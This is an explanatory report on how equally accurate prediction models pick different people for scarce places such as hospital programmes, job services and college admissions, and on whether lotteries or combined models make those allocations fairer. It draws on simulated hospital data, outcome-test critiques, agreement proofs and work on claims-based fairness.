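
| Models compared | Top 10% selected | Top 25% selected |
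|---|---|---|
| Penalised regression and random forest | 28% | 16% |
| Penalised regression and gradient boosting | 28% | 16% |
| Random forest and gradient boosting | 21% | 10% |

When only 10% of cases are selected, even the two most similar models, gradient boosting and the random forest, fill more than a fifth of the places differently. Each selects about 8,970 cases, including about 1,900 that the other doesn't. Gradient boosting selects only about 50 more cases of long-term unemployment, and this difference must come from the two sets of 1,900, since the remaining cases are on both lists. An employment service could exchange one set for the other and help almost the same number of people who would otherwise be unemployed for over a year.

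The choice of model would still affect what kind of people get help. Among the top 10%, the jobseekers selected by the penalised regression were younger and had earned less in their last job than those selected by the other two models. Bach and colleagues suggest that the models have similar results partly because each finds a different portion of the long-term unemployed.

These disagreements are much larger than those in the hospital data, but the two studies varied different things. Watson-Daniels and colleagues compared linear models that all performed nearly as well as the best one on the same data. Bach and colleagues compared different kinds of model, as an institution might when deciding which to buy or build, and didn't require them to perform within a set tolerance of the best. Their fourth model, an ordinary logistic regression, was less accurate, and its top 10% differed from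 the other three lists by 30–38%. A service would therefore be wrong to assume that lists that disagree are always equally good.

### College applicants

Even models of the same kind can disagree substantially if they learn from different samples. In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) studied a selective American university that uses predicted chances of admission to decide which applications staff review first. They trained 1,000 models by the same method, each on a different random resample of past applications. Each model then placed 20% of 15,540 new applicants in a top pool.

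About 9% of applicants were consistently in the top pool, meaning at least 97.5% of the models put them there. Another 60% were consistently outside it, and the results for the remaining 31% depended on the model. Since the top pool holds 20% of applicants, the consistent 9% fill less than half of it, and the training sample largely determines who gets the other places. Removing information about race from the models shrank the consistently selected group to 5% and increased the group whose results depended on the model to 42%.

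Being in the top pool doesn't guarantee admission, but Lee, Harvey and colleagues argue that it probably matters, because a class may be full before staff reach equally good applicants further down the list. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment from the 2021–22 admissions cycle that tested whether admissions officers are influenced by the particular score they see. They built two similarly accurate models for a selective American university, one trained on a single year of applications and the other on two. For each of 19,545 applicants, they chose at random which model's score the officers would see. The scores ran from 1 to 10, each covering a tenth of the applicants.

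The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. Within this group, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21). The effect didn't grow consistently when the two scores were further apart.

The experiment was large enough to rule out an increase of much more than one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so even a one-point increase would improve their chances by about a quarter. Lee, Alvero and colleagues also can't tell whether the officers gave the scores little weight or used them but discounted small differences. The university presented the scores as a rough guide and never used them as a cutoff, and the officers also read essays and recommendation letters. When a programme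 automatically gives its places to the applicants with the highest scores, nobody has the chance to disregard a difference of 0.003.

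## How many of these selections did equally accurate models find in a hospital programme?

The models produced very few of the equally good selections, and those they did produce shared most of their patients. Jain and colleagues trained models on the synthetic hospital data and kept those whose loss was close to the best model's. For a pool of 1,000 patients, of whom 320 qualified for 250 places, one search method produced 999 such models. Top-k selection with these models gave only 54 distinct allocations.

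The 999 models produced only 54 different allocations, an average of about 18 models per allocation. Drawing 999 allocations at random from the 8.4 × 10¹³⁸ equal-utility allocations that exist in a pool like this would almost certainly give 999 different ones. Comparing 54 with 999 is more informative than comparing it with the total, because no search could cover more than a tiny fraction of the total.

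### Setting up the experiment

Jain and colleagues ran 250 simulations, each with 1,000 patients. Their models predicted whether a patient had enough chronic illnesses to qualify for the programme. The researchers varied the cut-off for qualifying (at least one, two or three illnesses) and the share of patients who got a place (10%, 25% or 50%).

About 55% of the patients have at least one chronic illness and about 32% have at least two. The cut-off and the number of places determine the smallest share of qualified patients that a single allocation could leave out, however good the model is. The table gives this share.

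| Places for 1,000 patients | 550 qualified | 320 qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 69% |
| 250 | 55% | 22% |
| 500 | 9% | 0% |

With 500 places and 320 qualified patients, the hospital could in principle take them all, so a qualified patient would be left out only because of a prediction error. With 100 places and 550 qualified patients, most would miss out even if the hospital knew exactly who was ill.

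The researchers set the loss tolerance at 0.01. If the loss is cross-entropy, this allows the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigned to the actual outcomes to fall by about 1%, for example from 0.700 to 0.693. Because the tolerance applies to loss rather than utility, two models in the set can select slightly different numbers of qualified patients. A *recovered allocation* is one produced by top-k selection with one of these models. Most of the comparisons below assume that each pool's recovered allocations select about the same number of qualified patients.

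### Four ways of finding models

Listing every model in a Rashomon set is generally intractable, as Singh and Castillo note. Jain and colleagues therefore used four methods that each find some of the models.

One method trains each model on a different subset of the recorded features. A model trained without past hospital stays, for instance, may get much of the same information from past costs. Its overall loss may hardly change, but it will give a different score to a patient who had long stays and low costs.

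Another trains each model on a different random resample of the training data, as Cooper and colleagues did in their work on self-consistency. The usual procedure, *bootstrapping*, draws as many records as there were originally and puts each one back after drawing it, so some records appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. How much this changes the predictions depends heavily on the data. When Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests this way on the COMPAS data, almost a quarter of people had a self-consistency of about 0.5, so their predictions were close to a coin toss. On a standard dataset about adults' incomes, most people's self-consistency was above 0.9. Neither test limited how many people could get a positive prediction.

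The researchers also retrained models on the same records in a different order. Many models learn from a small batch of records at a time and adjust their weights after each batch, so the order affects the final weights. These models all learn from the same information, so any disagreement between them comes from the arbitrary order of the records.

The last method, *weight perturbation*, comes from *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022). It starts with a trained model and adjusts the weights to push one person's predicted probability as far as possible in one direction while keeping the loss within the tolerance. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) points out that this has to be repeated for every person and every possible outcome. For 1,000 patients and a yes-or-no outcome, a full analysis would take 2,000 rounds of training.

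Weight perturbation produced the 999 models and 54 allocations. Hsu and Calmon developed it to measure how much one person's score can vary, and they prove that two models are enough to capture their measure of that variation when the outcome is yes-or-no. But a model that changes one person's score may still select the same people. Suppose the lowest selected score is 0.60. Raising a patient's score from 0.30 to 0.36 gives a new model, but the same 250 people get places if the other patients keep their order. Doing this for other patients far below the cutoff may add more models without changing the selection. A new score is likely to change the selection only if the patient starts near the cutoff, and even then it may change only one place.

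Even the 54 distinct allocations might offer little choice, because two allocations count as distinct when they differ by as little as one patient. To find out, we need to know which patients each allocation selects.

### Qualified patients whom no model selected

There were 250 places for 320 qualified patients. Jain and colleagues found that between 10% and 29% of the qualified patients, depending on the method used to find the models, didn't get a place under any of the recovered allocations.

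Those figures don't measure the harm done by relying on similar models, because a single allocation that selects 219 qualified patients already leaves out the other 101, or 32%. Of these, 70 miss out because there are only 250 places, and the other 31 because the hospital gave 31 places to patients who weren't qualified. Trying many models lowered that share. The most varied method left out about 32 qualified patients, so its models reached about 69 whom a single allocation would miss. The least varied method left out about 93, so its models reached only eight more.

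Random equal-utility allocations give a sense of how small these gains are. Each one selects a given qualified patient with probability k′/n′ (the number of qualified patients selected, divided by the number in the pool), so the chance that m independent draws all miss that patient is

(1 − k′/n′)ᵐ.

With k′ = 219 and n′ = 320, two random equal-utility allocations would together miss 10% of the qualified patients. The most varied of the four methods reached no more qualified patients than that. Five random allocations would miss about one patient, and 54 would miss practically nobody.

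Overlap matters even more when places are scarcer. In one case in the experiment, with 100 places and 550 qualified patients, 11 distinct allocations together left out 81% of the qualified patients. The small number of allocations doesn't explain this by itself, because 11 random equal-utility allocations would miss only about 12% if each selected 96 qualified patients.

The 11 recovered allocations have room for 1,056 qualified patients in total, nearly two places for each of the 550. Yet they reached only about 105 different qualified patients. A single allocation would have reached 96, so the other ten together added about nine.

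The table converts each result into the number of random equal-utility allocations that would reach as many qualified patients.

| Setting | Left out by one allocation | Left out by all recovered allocations | Equivalent number of random allocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 places, 320 qualified, most varied method | 32% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 250 places, 320 qualified, least varied method | 32% | 29% | 1.1 |
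| 100 places, 550 qualified, 11 allocations | 83% | 81% | 1.1 |

This comparison measures how much the recovered allocations overlap. It leaves open whether the hospital could have done better with the information it had.

The share of patients never selected also doesn't show how often the other patients are selected. A patient counts as reached whether one of the 999 models selects them or all 999 do. If the hospital picked a model at random, a patient selected by only one model would have a 0.1% chance of a place, while a patient selected by all of them would be certain of one. Adding models can also lower the share but never raise it, so a method that yields more models has an advantage in this comparison.

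### How often two selections agree

Pairwise consistency is the chance that a patient has the same outcome under two allocations drawn at random. It avoids both problems because it depends on how often each patient gets a place. With 250 places and 320 qualified patients, random equal-utility allocations have a consistency of 0.80, which serves as the baseline for comparison.

If each allocation recovered by the least varied method selected 219 qualified patients, the method's consistency must be at least about 0.92. Its allocations selected about 227 different qualified patients in total, so in any pair, each could include at most eight that the other left out. Each could also include at most 31 unqualified patients that the other left out, since each selected only 31. The two allocations could therefore give different outcomes to at most 78 of the 1,000 patients.

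For the 11 allocations with 100 places and 550 qualified patients, the same reasoning gives a consistency of at least 0.97. Random equal-utility allocations in that pool would have a consistency of about 0.83.

The share of places that change at a given consistency depends on the size of the programme. If C is the consistency and s is the share of the pool that gets a place, the average share of places that go to different people is (1 − C)/(2s).

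| Share selected | Lowest possible consistency of two selections | Share of places that differ if consistency is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 50% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 10% |

A consistency of 0.90 would mean that half the places go to different patients in a programme for 10% of patients, but only a tenth do in a programme for 50%. Comparing each result with random allocations of the same size is therefore safer than comparing it with results for other programme sizes. With 100 places, a consistency of 0.97 means that at most about 13 places differ between two recovered allocations, compared with about 83 between two random ones.

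### The illness ratio

One hope for the Rashomon set is that it contains equally accurate models that discriminate less. To test this, Jain and colleagues divided the average number of chronic illnesses among the selected Black patients by the average among the selected White patients. If the Black patients averaged 4.0 illnesses and the White patients 3.2, this *illness ratio* would be 1.25. A ratio above 1 may mean that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place.

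The researchers compare the ratios for the allocations the models found with the ratio for a reference allocation, which is meant to represent the least discriminatory selection with the same utility. They take the difference as evidence that less discriminatory selections exist which the models don't find. Both the ratio and the reference make that conclusion less secure than it appears.

#### Sicker patients without a higher bar

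The ratio can be above 1 even if the hospital treats everyone alike. In the original hospital data, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients had an average of 1.90 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 1.20. The ratio was therefore about 1.6 before anyone was selected, and it would be about the same if the hospital filled its places by a lottery among all its patients.

Suppose instead that the hospital selects everyone with at least two illnesses. Half of the selected White patients have two illnesses and half have four, for an average of three. Half of the selected Black patients have two and half have six, for an average of four. The ratio of the Black average to the White average is 1.33, although both groups faced the same cut-off.

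Economists call this comparison of averages an *outcome test*. Its problem, known as *infra-marginality*, is that the average person selected may be far from the margin where the decision was close. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain this in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* with an example of police searches. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches then find contraband on 75% of the White drivers searched and 50% of the Black drivers searched, which looks like a lower bar for searching Black drivers even though the bar is the same. Using data on 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they found that the outcome test can also mislead in practice.

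The same problem affects other health data. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) warns against judging access to tests by comparing the share of positive results, because infection rates were much higher among Black people than White people.

Jain and colleagues call their comparison a threshold test, but Simoiu and colleagues use that name for a method that tries to solve this problem. That method jointly estimates the distribution of risk within each group and the cutoff each group faces, while the illness ratio estimates neither. Obermeyer and colleagues mainly compared Black and White patients with the same score, which comes much closer than the illness ratio to testing whether two patients at the cutoff were equally ill.

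#### Lowering the ratio by leaving out the sickest

The illness ratio also doesn't measure how many Black patients get a place. Suppose a hospital selects 30 Black patients, ten with six illnesses each and 20 with three each. They average four illnesses, and the White patients selected average three, so the ratio is 1.33. The hospital then gives the places of the ten sickest Black patients to White patients with three illnesses each. The ratio falls to 1, but the programme now has a third fewer Black patients.

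Everyone in that exchange has at least three illnesses, so utility doesn't change under any of the three cut-offs in the experiment. Taking the exchange further could push the ratio below 1, with the hospital picking the sickest White patients and the qualified Black patients with the fewest illnesses. The equal-utility allocation with the lowest ratio could then be a poor choice for Black patients. It would be better to look for a ratio close to that of a fair selection from the same pool, and to consider how many Black patients are selected and how ill the patients left out are.

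When few patients get places, each one also affects the ratio more. If the programme selects 25 Black patients with an average of four illnesses, replacing one who has ten illnesses with one who has two lowers their average, and so the ratio, by 8%.

#### The reference allocation

Jain and colleagues built the reference allocation from the patients' actual illnesses, information no model had when it scored the patients. The reference allocation can show that a selection with a lower ratio existed, but not that anyone could have identified it beforehand.

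The reference is also not the selection with the lowest possible illness ratio, as the researchers acknowledge in their notes. When 10% of patients got places, some recovered allocations had a lower ratio. In those settings, "least discriminatory" doesn't describe the reference accurately, and the distance from it can't measure how much fairness the models missed.

The error doesn't always favour the researchers' argument. Where every recovered allocation has a higher ratio than the reference, the true minimum is at least as far from them as the reference is, so the comparison understates the distance. But the true minimum may itself be undesirable, for the reasons above.

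The researchers' four methods may also have missed less discriminatory models, because none of them looks for a low illness ratio. Singh and Castillo describe separate work that searches the Rashomon set directly for such models. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about what developers will get by retraining a model many times than about the least discriminatory model they could find by searching for it.

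### Older patients under an averaged model

Another hope is that combining many good models will give fairer decisions than relying on one. A simple way to combine them is to average each patient's scores across all the models and select the patients with the highest averages. Jain and colleagues found that this selected an older group of patients.

Some of that is expected. Chronic illness becomes more common with age, so an accurate selection will usually be older than the pool as a whole. The concern is for younger patients who also qualify, since in this experiment a 40-year-old with two chronic illnesses contributes as much to utility as a 75-year-old with two.

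Averaging can remove the small chance that such a patient had. Suppose the cutoff is 0.55, and three models give the older patient scores of 0.80, 0.76 and 0.78 and the younger patient scores of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.51. Choosing one of the models at random would give the younger patient a one-in-three chance of a place. The younger patient's average score is 0.52, so the averaged model never selects them if the cutoff stays the same. The average reflects what most of the models have in common, which here is a lower score for the younger patient.

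### How far the results extend

The 250 simulations make it unlikely that the results are due to one unusual pool of patients, but every pool comes from the same artificial records, based on one hospital. Another hospital might record different features or have patients whose illnesses are harder to predict, and its models might then disagree about many more people. The contrast between the two datasets that Cooper and colleagues tested suggests that such differences could be large.

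The simulated programmes are also much bigger than the real one, in which the algorithm automatically marked only the top 3% of patients. Enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the sample that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. With places for 3% of a pool in which 55% qualify, any allocation would leave out almost 95% of the qualified patients. Switching between models tends to change a larger share of places when there are fewer places, so the smallest simulated programme, with places for 10% of the pool, may not be a reliable guide to overlap at 3%.

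Every allocation found in this comparison comes from top-k selection, so each model contributes only one, however close the patients' scores are. The same 999 models could have produced far more than 54 allocations if the hospital had drawn lots among patients near the cutoff. Jain and colleagues tested lotteries separately.

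## Why does top-k selection miss the rest, and could anyone have chosen them?

Without ties, each model gives only one allocation, so 999 models can give at most 999. If seven patients share the score at the cutoff and three places remain, there are C(7, 3) = 35 ways to fill them, all with the same expected utility. Ties are rare when scores run to many decimal places, and more common when scores are sums of a few whole-number points.

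This limit explains little of the shortfall in the hospital experiment. With 250 places and 320 qualified patients, Jain and colleagues got 997 different allocations from 997 models trained on resampled records, but two of them typically shared about 235 patients. Two random equal-utility allocations would share about 151.

Some of the similarity comes from how the researchers looked for models. In the method that reorders the records, they count a neural network as a new model after each pass through the data, though one more pass may change it very little. Weight perturbation also produces variants of an already trained network. The other two methods train new models from scratch, which takes more computing and gives more varied selections.

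Even models trained from scratch learn the same main patterns. Someone with five chronic illnesses last year will probably still have several next year, and a model that missed this would have a high loss. Every good model therefore ranks such patients near the top, and the models differ mostly on patients closer to the cutoff.

### What the loss leaves out

Loss averages a model's errors over everyone, while utility depends only on who is in the top k. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients each have a 2% chance of being qualified, but a model predicts 20% for each of them. This raises the expected cross-entropy loss over the whole pool by about 0.046, more than four times the tolerance in the hospital experiment. If the cutoff is near 0.6, the mistake doesn't change who gets a place. But a search for models with near-lowest loss would discard this model, along with any unusual but equally good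 selection it produced.

Loss is also calculated from past records, whereas utility depends on new patients. In the same hospital setting, the scoring systems had the lowest loss of the four methods but selected about one fewer qualified patient per 250 places than the neural networks. That difference is tiny, so the mismatch did little harm among the models the researchers kept, but its effect on the models they discarded is unknown.

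### Qualified patients with low scores in every model

All the models learn from the same records, which is a more serious limit. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 30 of them will turn out to be qualified. Any model must give all 100 the same score, and the score with the lowest loss is 0.30. Raising it to 0.60 would add about 0.018 to the loss over a pool of 1,000, which is more than the tolerance allows. If the cutoff is 0.60, none of the 30 gets a place under any good model. A model that selected them would also have to select the other 70.

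Records can also understate some groups' needs. In Jain and colleagues' plots, Black patients score systematically lower than equally sick White patients across all the equally good models. The models don't use race, but 13 of their 23 inputs are medical costs from the previous year. Black patients at this hospital cost less than equally sick White patients, so a model that treats high costs as a sign of future illness will tend to underrate them. Changing the target from cost to illness, as Jain and colleagues did, doesn't remove this problem if the inputs still reflect unequal access to care.

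### Why good models tend to agree

There is also a mathematical reason for the overlap. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with a third that averages their scores. When the two disagree, the third model's squared error is lower than the mean of their squared errors, and the difference grows with their disagreement. If both models are already close to the best possible, averaging can't improve on them much, so they can't disagree by much.

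Let f₁ and f₂ be the two models' scores for a person, and let r₁ and r₂ be their errors, meaning the score minus the outcome. The difference between the errors is the same as the difference between the scores. Let f̄ be the average of the two models, MSE the mean squared error, and R the lowest MSE that any model in the class can achieve. Then:

1. For each person, (r₁ − r₂)² = 2r₁² + 2r₂² − 4((r₁ + r₂)/2)².
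2. Averaging over everyone, the mean squared difference between the scores is 2 MSE(f₁) + 2 MSE(f₂) − 4 MSE(f̄).
3. If both models are within ε of the best, and the class also contains f̄, this is at most 4(R + ε) − 4R = 4ε.

Linear models can reach this limit. Their Rashomon set is a ball of radius √ε around the best model, so two models on opposite sides are 2√ε apart, a squared distance of 4ε.

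R cancels out in the last step, so good models can agree without being accurate. If the records contained no information about future illness, every good model would give everyone roughly the same score. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right about a particular patient.

The proof doesn't strictly cover the models in the hospital experiment. It requires the class to contain the average of any two of its models, and neural networks of a fixed size don't meet this condition. Averaging two networks with n internal units each generally takes a network with 2n. Eaton and colleagues therefore add a term for how much a larger network would help:

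mean squared difference ≤ 4(Rₙ − R₂ₙ + ε).

Here Rₙ is the lowest error that a network with n units can achieve. If ε is 0.01 and doubling the size would lower that error by 0.002, the limit rises from 0.040 to 0.048. When doubling the size no longer lowers the error, the added term disappears. The scoring systems don't meet the condition either, because averaging two of them can produce fractional weights and too many features. The experiment also used cross-entropy instead of squared error. Eaton and colleagues extend their argument to other losses, and for cross-entropy the limit is 8ε, again provided the class contains the average.

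The limit is also too loose to explain the experiment's results by itself. With a tolerance of 0.01 in squared error, two models' scores could differ by 0.2 in root mean square. If the scores of 1,000 patients were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 80 of the 250 places could then go to different people, by the estimate used earlier for score changes. In the experiment, only about 5 to 25 places differed on average, depending on the method.

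Models that usually agree can still disagree on unusual cases. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that when someone alters the inputs to fool one good model, others in a sufficiently varied Rashomon set can stay accurate because they rely on different features.

### Do independently built models agree too much?

Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

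In another test, Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. The models' errors were again correlated. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers measured every model's error against the same human rating. If that rating was too high, every model would appear to err in the same direction.

Whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) points out that two models often succeed and fail together just because some questions are easy and others are hard. After adjusting for each question's difficulty, the paper found that much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases the excess became slightly negative.

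That correction can go too far. If all the models in a comparison are alike, the mistakes they share seem to come from hard questions. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests to predict people's incomes, and the forests seemed to make independent errors until they were compared with other kinds of model. *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, a study of 50 language models on six prediction tasks, found that the models were similar, but that rewording the prompt alone produced some variety from a single model.

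The hospital experiment has the same problem. Random equal-utility allocations are drawn as if all 320 qualified patients were equally easy to find. If some are hard to recognise from any records the hospital could reasonably keep, even good models would probably miss them more often, and some of the overlap would be due to the limits of the records rather than to the models.

### The hindsight objection

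The main objection to using equal-utility allocations as a standard is that nobody can identify them until the outcomes are known. Before then, the top k may well be the best available choice.

If each score is a person's true chance of being qualified, given everything in the records, top-k selection has the highest expected utility. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) prove a version of this in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* for programmes that try to find the people in greatest need. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) contains a similar proof for a general measure of utility under a limited budget, and also shows that no other kind of rule does as well.

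Consider replacing a selected patient who has a 0.9 chance of being qualified with one who has a 0.5 chance. If the two outcomes are independent, there are four possibilities:

| Patient with a 0.9 chance | Patient with a 0.5 chance | Probability | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| qualified | qualified | 0.45 | none |
| qualified | not qualified | 0.45 | one fewer qualified person |
| not qualified | qualified | 0.05 | one more qualified person |
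| not qualified | not qualified | 0.05 | none |

The result is equal half the time, worse 45% of the time and better 5% of the time. The expected loss is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4 qualified people.

Half of these swaps make no difference to utility, but the hospital can't choose only those in advance. If it made ten such swaps, it would expect to lose four qualified people and would have only about a 3% chance of doing as well as before. An equal-utility allocation picked at random replaces about 99 of the 250 patients. Counting such allocations afterwards includes the combinations of swaps that happened to leave utility unchanged and leaves out the many more that would have lowered it.

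### The reply

Jain and colleagues accept that choosing the highest expected utility may be the best an institution can do with the information it has. But they argue that most institutions ultimately care about realised utility, so the existence of so many other successful selections should prompt institutions to collect the information needed to find more of them. They suggest using past cases to compare the selections that looked best beforehand with those that turned out equally good, which could expose weaknesses in the data.

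They also note that the data support more than one set of scores. The objection depends on knowing that one patient has a 0.9 chance and the other 0.5, but another equally good model might give them 0.8 and 0.6. This weakens the objection for patients near the cutoff, but does little to weaken it for patients who get a low score from every good model.

Their reply also appeals to fairness. The philosopher John Broome holds that people can have claims to a good, and that fairness means satisfying those claims in proportion to their strength. If a claim to a place depends on being qualified, two equally qualified patients should have equal chances, however different their records look. Top-k selection favours the one whose record shows the need more clearly. Jain and colleagues suggest that institutions should look for better information and be ready to offer some compensation to people whose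 claims they failed to meet. Compensation could be justified even if the hospital had made the best possible use of its data.

The reply is right that the missing selections point to missing information, but their number is a poor measure of how much information is missing. Even if the hospital knew who was qualified, there would still be about 5 × 10⁷¹ ways to fill 250 places from 320 qualified patients. A better measure is how many places go to unqualified patients when there are enough qualified patients to fill them, which is 31 in this case.

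### Which selections were within reach?

Some of the missing selections would have been reasonable choices given the data the hospital already had, while others would have needed new information. The way of separating them below is this report's own analysis, not a result from Jain and colleagues.

An institution can check whether it could have chosen a missing selection by calculating that selection's expected utility under every good model available. If the utility is close enough to the best under at least one model for the institution to accept the loss, it could have chosen the selection by using that model or a rule other than top-k selection. If the utility is well below the best under every good model, only new information could have justified the choice.

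In the ten-person example from the start, each of the two models predicts 3.9 qualified people among its own top five. The table sorts the 60 equal-utility allocations by how far they fall short of 3.9 under whichever model gives the higher prediction.

| Expected loss the institution accepts | Within reach using the two models | Needing new information |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 58 |
| up to 0.3 qualified people | 6 | 54 |
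| up to 0.4 qualified people | 15 | 45 |

With no tolerance for expected loss, only the two top-k selections can be chosen. Accepting an expected loss of 0.3 adds four more. One of these is the selection A, B, C, E and G, in which E takes the place that D would get under model 1. The selection A, B, E, F and J cannot be chosen at any tolerance in the table, because the expected number of qualified people among those five is only 2.7 under both models.

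A better search might find a third good model that favours another combination, which would move some selections from the last column to the middle one. The institution also couldn't tell which near-ties would include exactly four qualified people, so choosing among them would mean accepting that some would include fewer and others more.

### What new information could change

An institution can choose to collect more information about only some people. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (2019) considers a lender that can investigate some applicants further before deciding who gets a loan. The method calculates the probability with which each applicant should get this extra screening, given a limited budget and a diversity requirement. It then bases the loan decisions on the updated estimates.

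Extra screening is usually most useful near the cutoff. Suppose the last place would go to a patient with a 0.55 chance of being qualified, but the hospital can first test one rejected patient to find out for certain whether they are qualified, and give them the place if they are. Testing someone with a 0.50 chance raises the chance that the place goes to a qualified person to 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.775. Testing someone with a 0.02 chance raises it only to 0.559. A hospital that tested the patients with the largest expected gain would therefore rarely find the qualified patients whom every model rates poorly. To find them, it might need a cheap new source of information about all its patients, such as a health questionnaire.

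Better information also can't create more places. If half the patients just below the cutoff are qualified, 62 extra places would help about 31 more qualified patients, as many as perfect predictions would.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare expanding a programme with improving its predictions. They measure the share of the people in greatest need whom the programme reaches, and assume that outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves. Over a wide range of conditions, a small increase in the share of people the programme can take helps at least as much as an equal increase in the share of variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. This holds, for example, when the predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variation and there are no more places than people in need. Better prediction helps more when the existing predictions explain almost nothing, or when they are nearly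 perfect and there are exactly as many places as people in need. They found a similar pattern in records of German jobseekers. The better investment still depends on what each improvement costs.

Better information would also make the choice of selection rule more important. If the hospital knew exactly which 320 patients were qualified, they would all score 1, and top-k selection would give no way to choose 250 of them.

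## Can lotteries or combined models reach more of these selections, and at what cost?

If a hospital knew which 320 patients were qualified, it could draw lots for its 250 places and give each patient a 78% chance. But hospitals have only scores, so a lottery will sometimes pass over someone with a higher score for someone with a lower one. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that fairness often requires this.

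### Claims and chances

Their argument starts from Broome's idea of a claim, which is a fairness-based reason for a particular person to receive a good. Need, merit and desert can all create claims. Suppose two patients need one kidney, and a hospital gives it to the one who would benefit more. On Broome's view, the other patient also had a claim, which the hospital overrode. If only total benefit mattered, the hospital would owe that patient nothing further. Claims differ from rights because they have to be compared with each other, whereas a right settles what must happen.

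A lottery can't give both patients the kidney, but Broome holds that a chance of getting it partly satisfies a claim. If equal claims call for equal chances, he argues, it is implausible that a slightly weaker claim should get no chance at all. Jain, Creel and Wilson draw two conditions from this:

1. People with stronger claims should have a better chance.
2. Stronger claims should not completely override weaker ones.

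Top-k selection breaks the second condition because it gives no chance to anyone outside the top k. It also breaks the first, because the person who just missed out has no more chance than the person in last place. An equal lottery among all applicants breaks the first condition too.

When an institution knows how strong each claim is, Jain, Creel and Wilson propose filling the places one at a time. In each round, a person's chance is their claim divided by the total of the claims still in the draw. Suppose four people with claims of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 compete for two places. Their chances are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% in the first round, and about 72%, 61%, 44% and 23% over both rounds. This meets both conditions, although exactly proportional chances would be 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%.

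The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when one claim is much stronger than another. Jain, Creel and Wilson adapt his example to two patients who need the same kidney, one with a 99% chance of surviving and the other with a 1% chance. A weighted lottery would give the kidney to the second patient one time in 100.

The expected loss of survivors doesn't explain why this seems so wrong. Compared with always choosing the stronger claim, the lottery lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.0098, exactly as much as it would if the two patients' chances were 51% and 49%. With those closer chances, the patient with the weaker claim wins often, but little is lost each time. Here that patient rarely wins, but when it happens, someone who would almost certainly have survived loses the kidney to someone who almost certainly won't.

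Jain, Creel and Wilson propose a *partial lottery*. People with the strongest claims get places outright, those with the weakest get none, and the institution holds a weighted draw for everyone in between. This does not meet the second condition for people with weak claims.

### A partial lottery for 100 places

In one version, the institution gives three-quarters of the places to the people with the highest scores and fills the rest by lottery from the next-highest scorers, a group twice as large as the number of places left. With 100 places, the top 75 people get in and the next 50 enter a lottery for the other 25. Suppose the scores of those 50 run evenly from 0.70 down to 0.50.

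| Rank | Chance under top-k selection | Chance under the partial lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1–75 | 100% | 100% |
| 76–100 | 100% | 56%, falling to 50% |
| 101–125 | 0% | 50%, falling to 44% |
| 126 and below | 0% | 0% |

On average, about 12 of the 100 places go to people whom top-k selection would have rejected, and the expected number of qualified people selected falls by about 1.2. A draw with equal chances would lower that number by about 1.3, so the weights matter little, because the scores are so similar.

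The partial lottery can produce any of C(50, 25), or about 1.3 × 10¹⁴, selections instead of just one, but all of them include the same 75 people and none includes anyone ranked below 125.

### Results in the hospital programme

Jain and colleagues later ran this lottery on the hospital data, with one model and 1,000 draws per pool. All 1,000 draws gave different selections. They also tested a wider version, in which half the places go to the top scorers and the next k people enter a lottery for the other half.

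A third lottery was open to every patient. It turns scores into weights using odds, where a score of 0.9 has odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9:

odds of the weight = (odds of the score / odds of μ)ᵛ

Jain and colleagues set the reference point μ to 1 − k/n, which is 0.75 when a quarter of patients get places. With v = 2, a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.9 and a score of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.1. A higher v increases the difference between these weights.

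The table shows the results for 250 places and 1,000 patients. The first row averages over the four ways of finding models.

| Rule | Utility, 320 qualified | Consistency, 320 qualified | Utility, 550 qualified | Consistency, 550 qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k with the models found | 0.876 | 0.98 | 0.952 | 0.96 |
| Partial lottery | 0.869 | 0.94 | 0.952 | 0.94 |
| Wider partial lottery | 0.834 | 0.88 | 0.943 | 0.88 |
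| Weighted lottery for everyone (v = 2) | 0.851 | 0.89 | 0.898 | 0.73 |
| Random equal-utility allocations | as top-k | 0.80 | as top-k | 0.71 |

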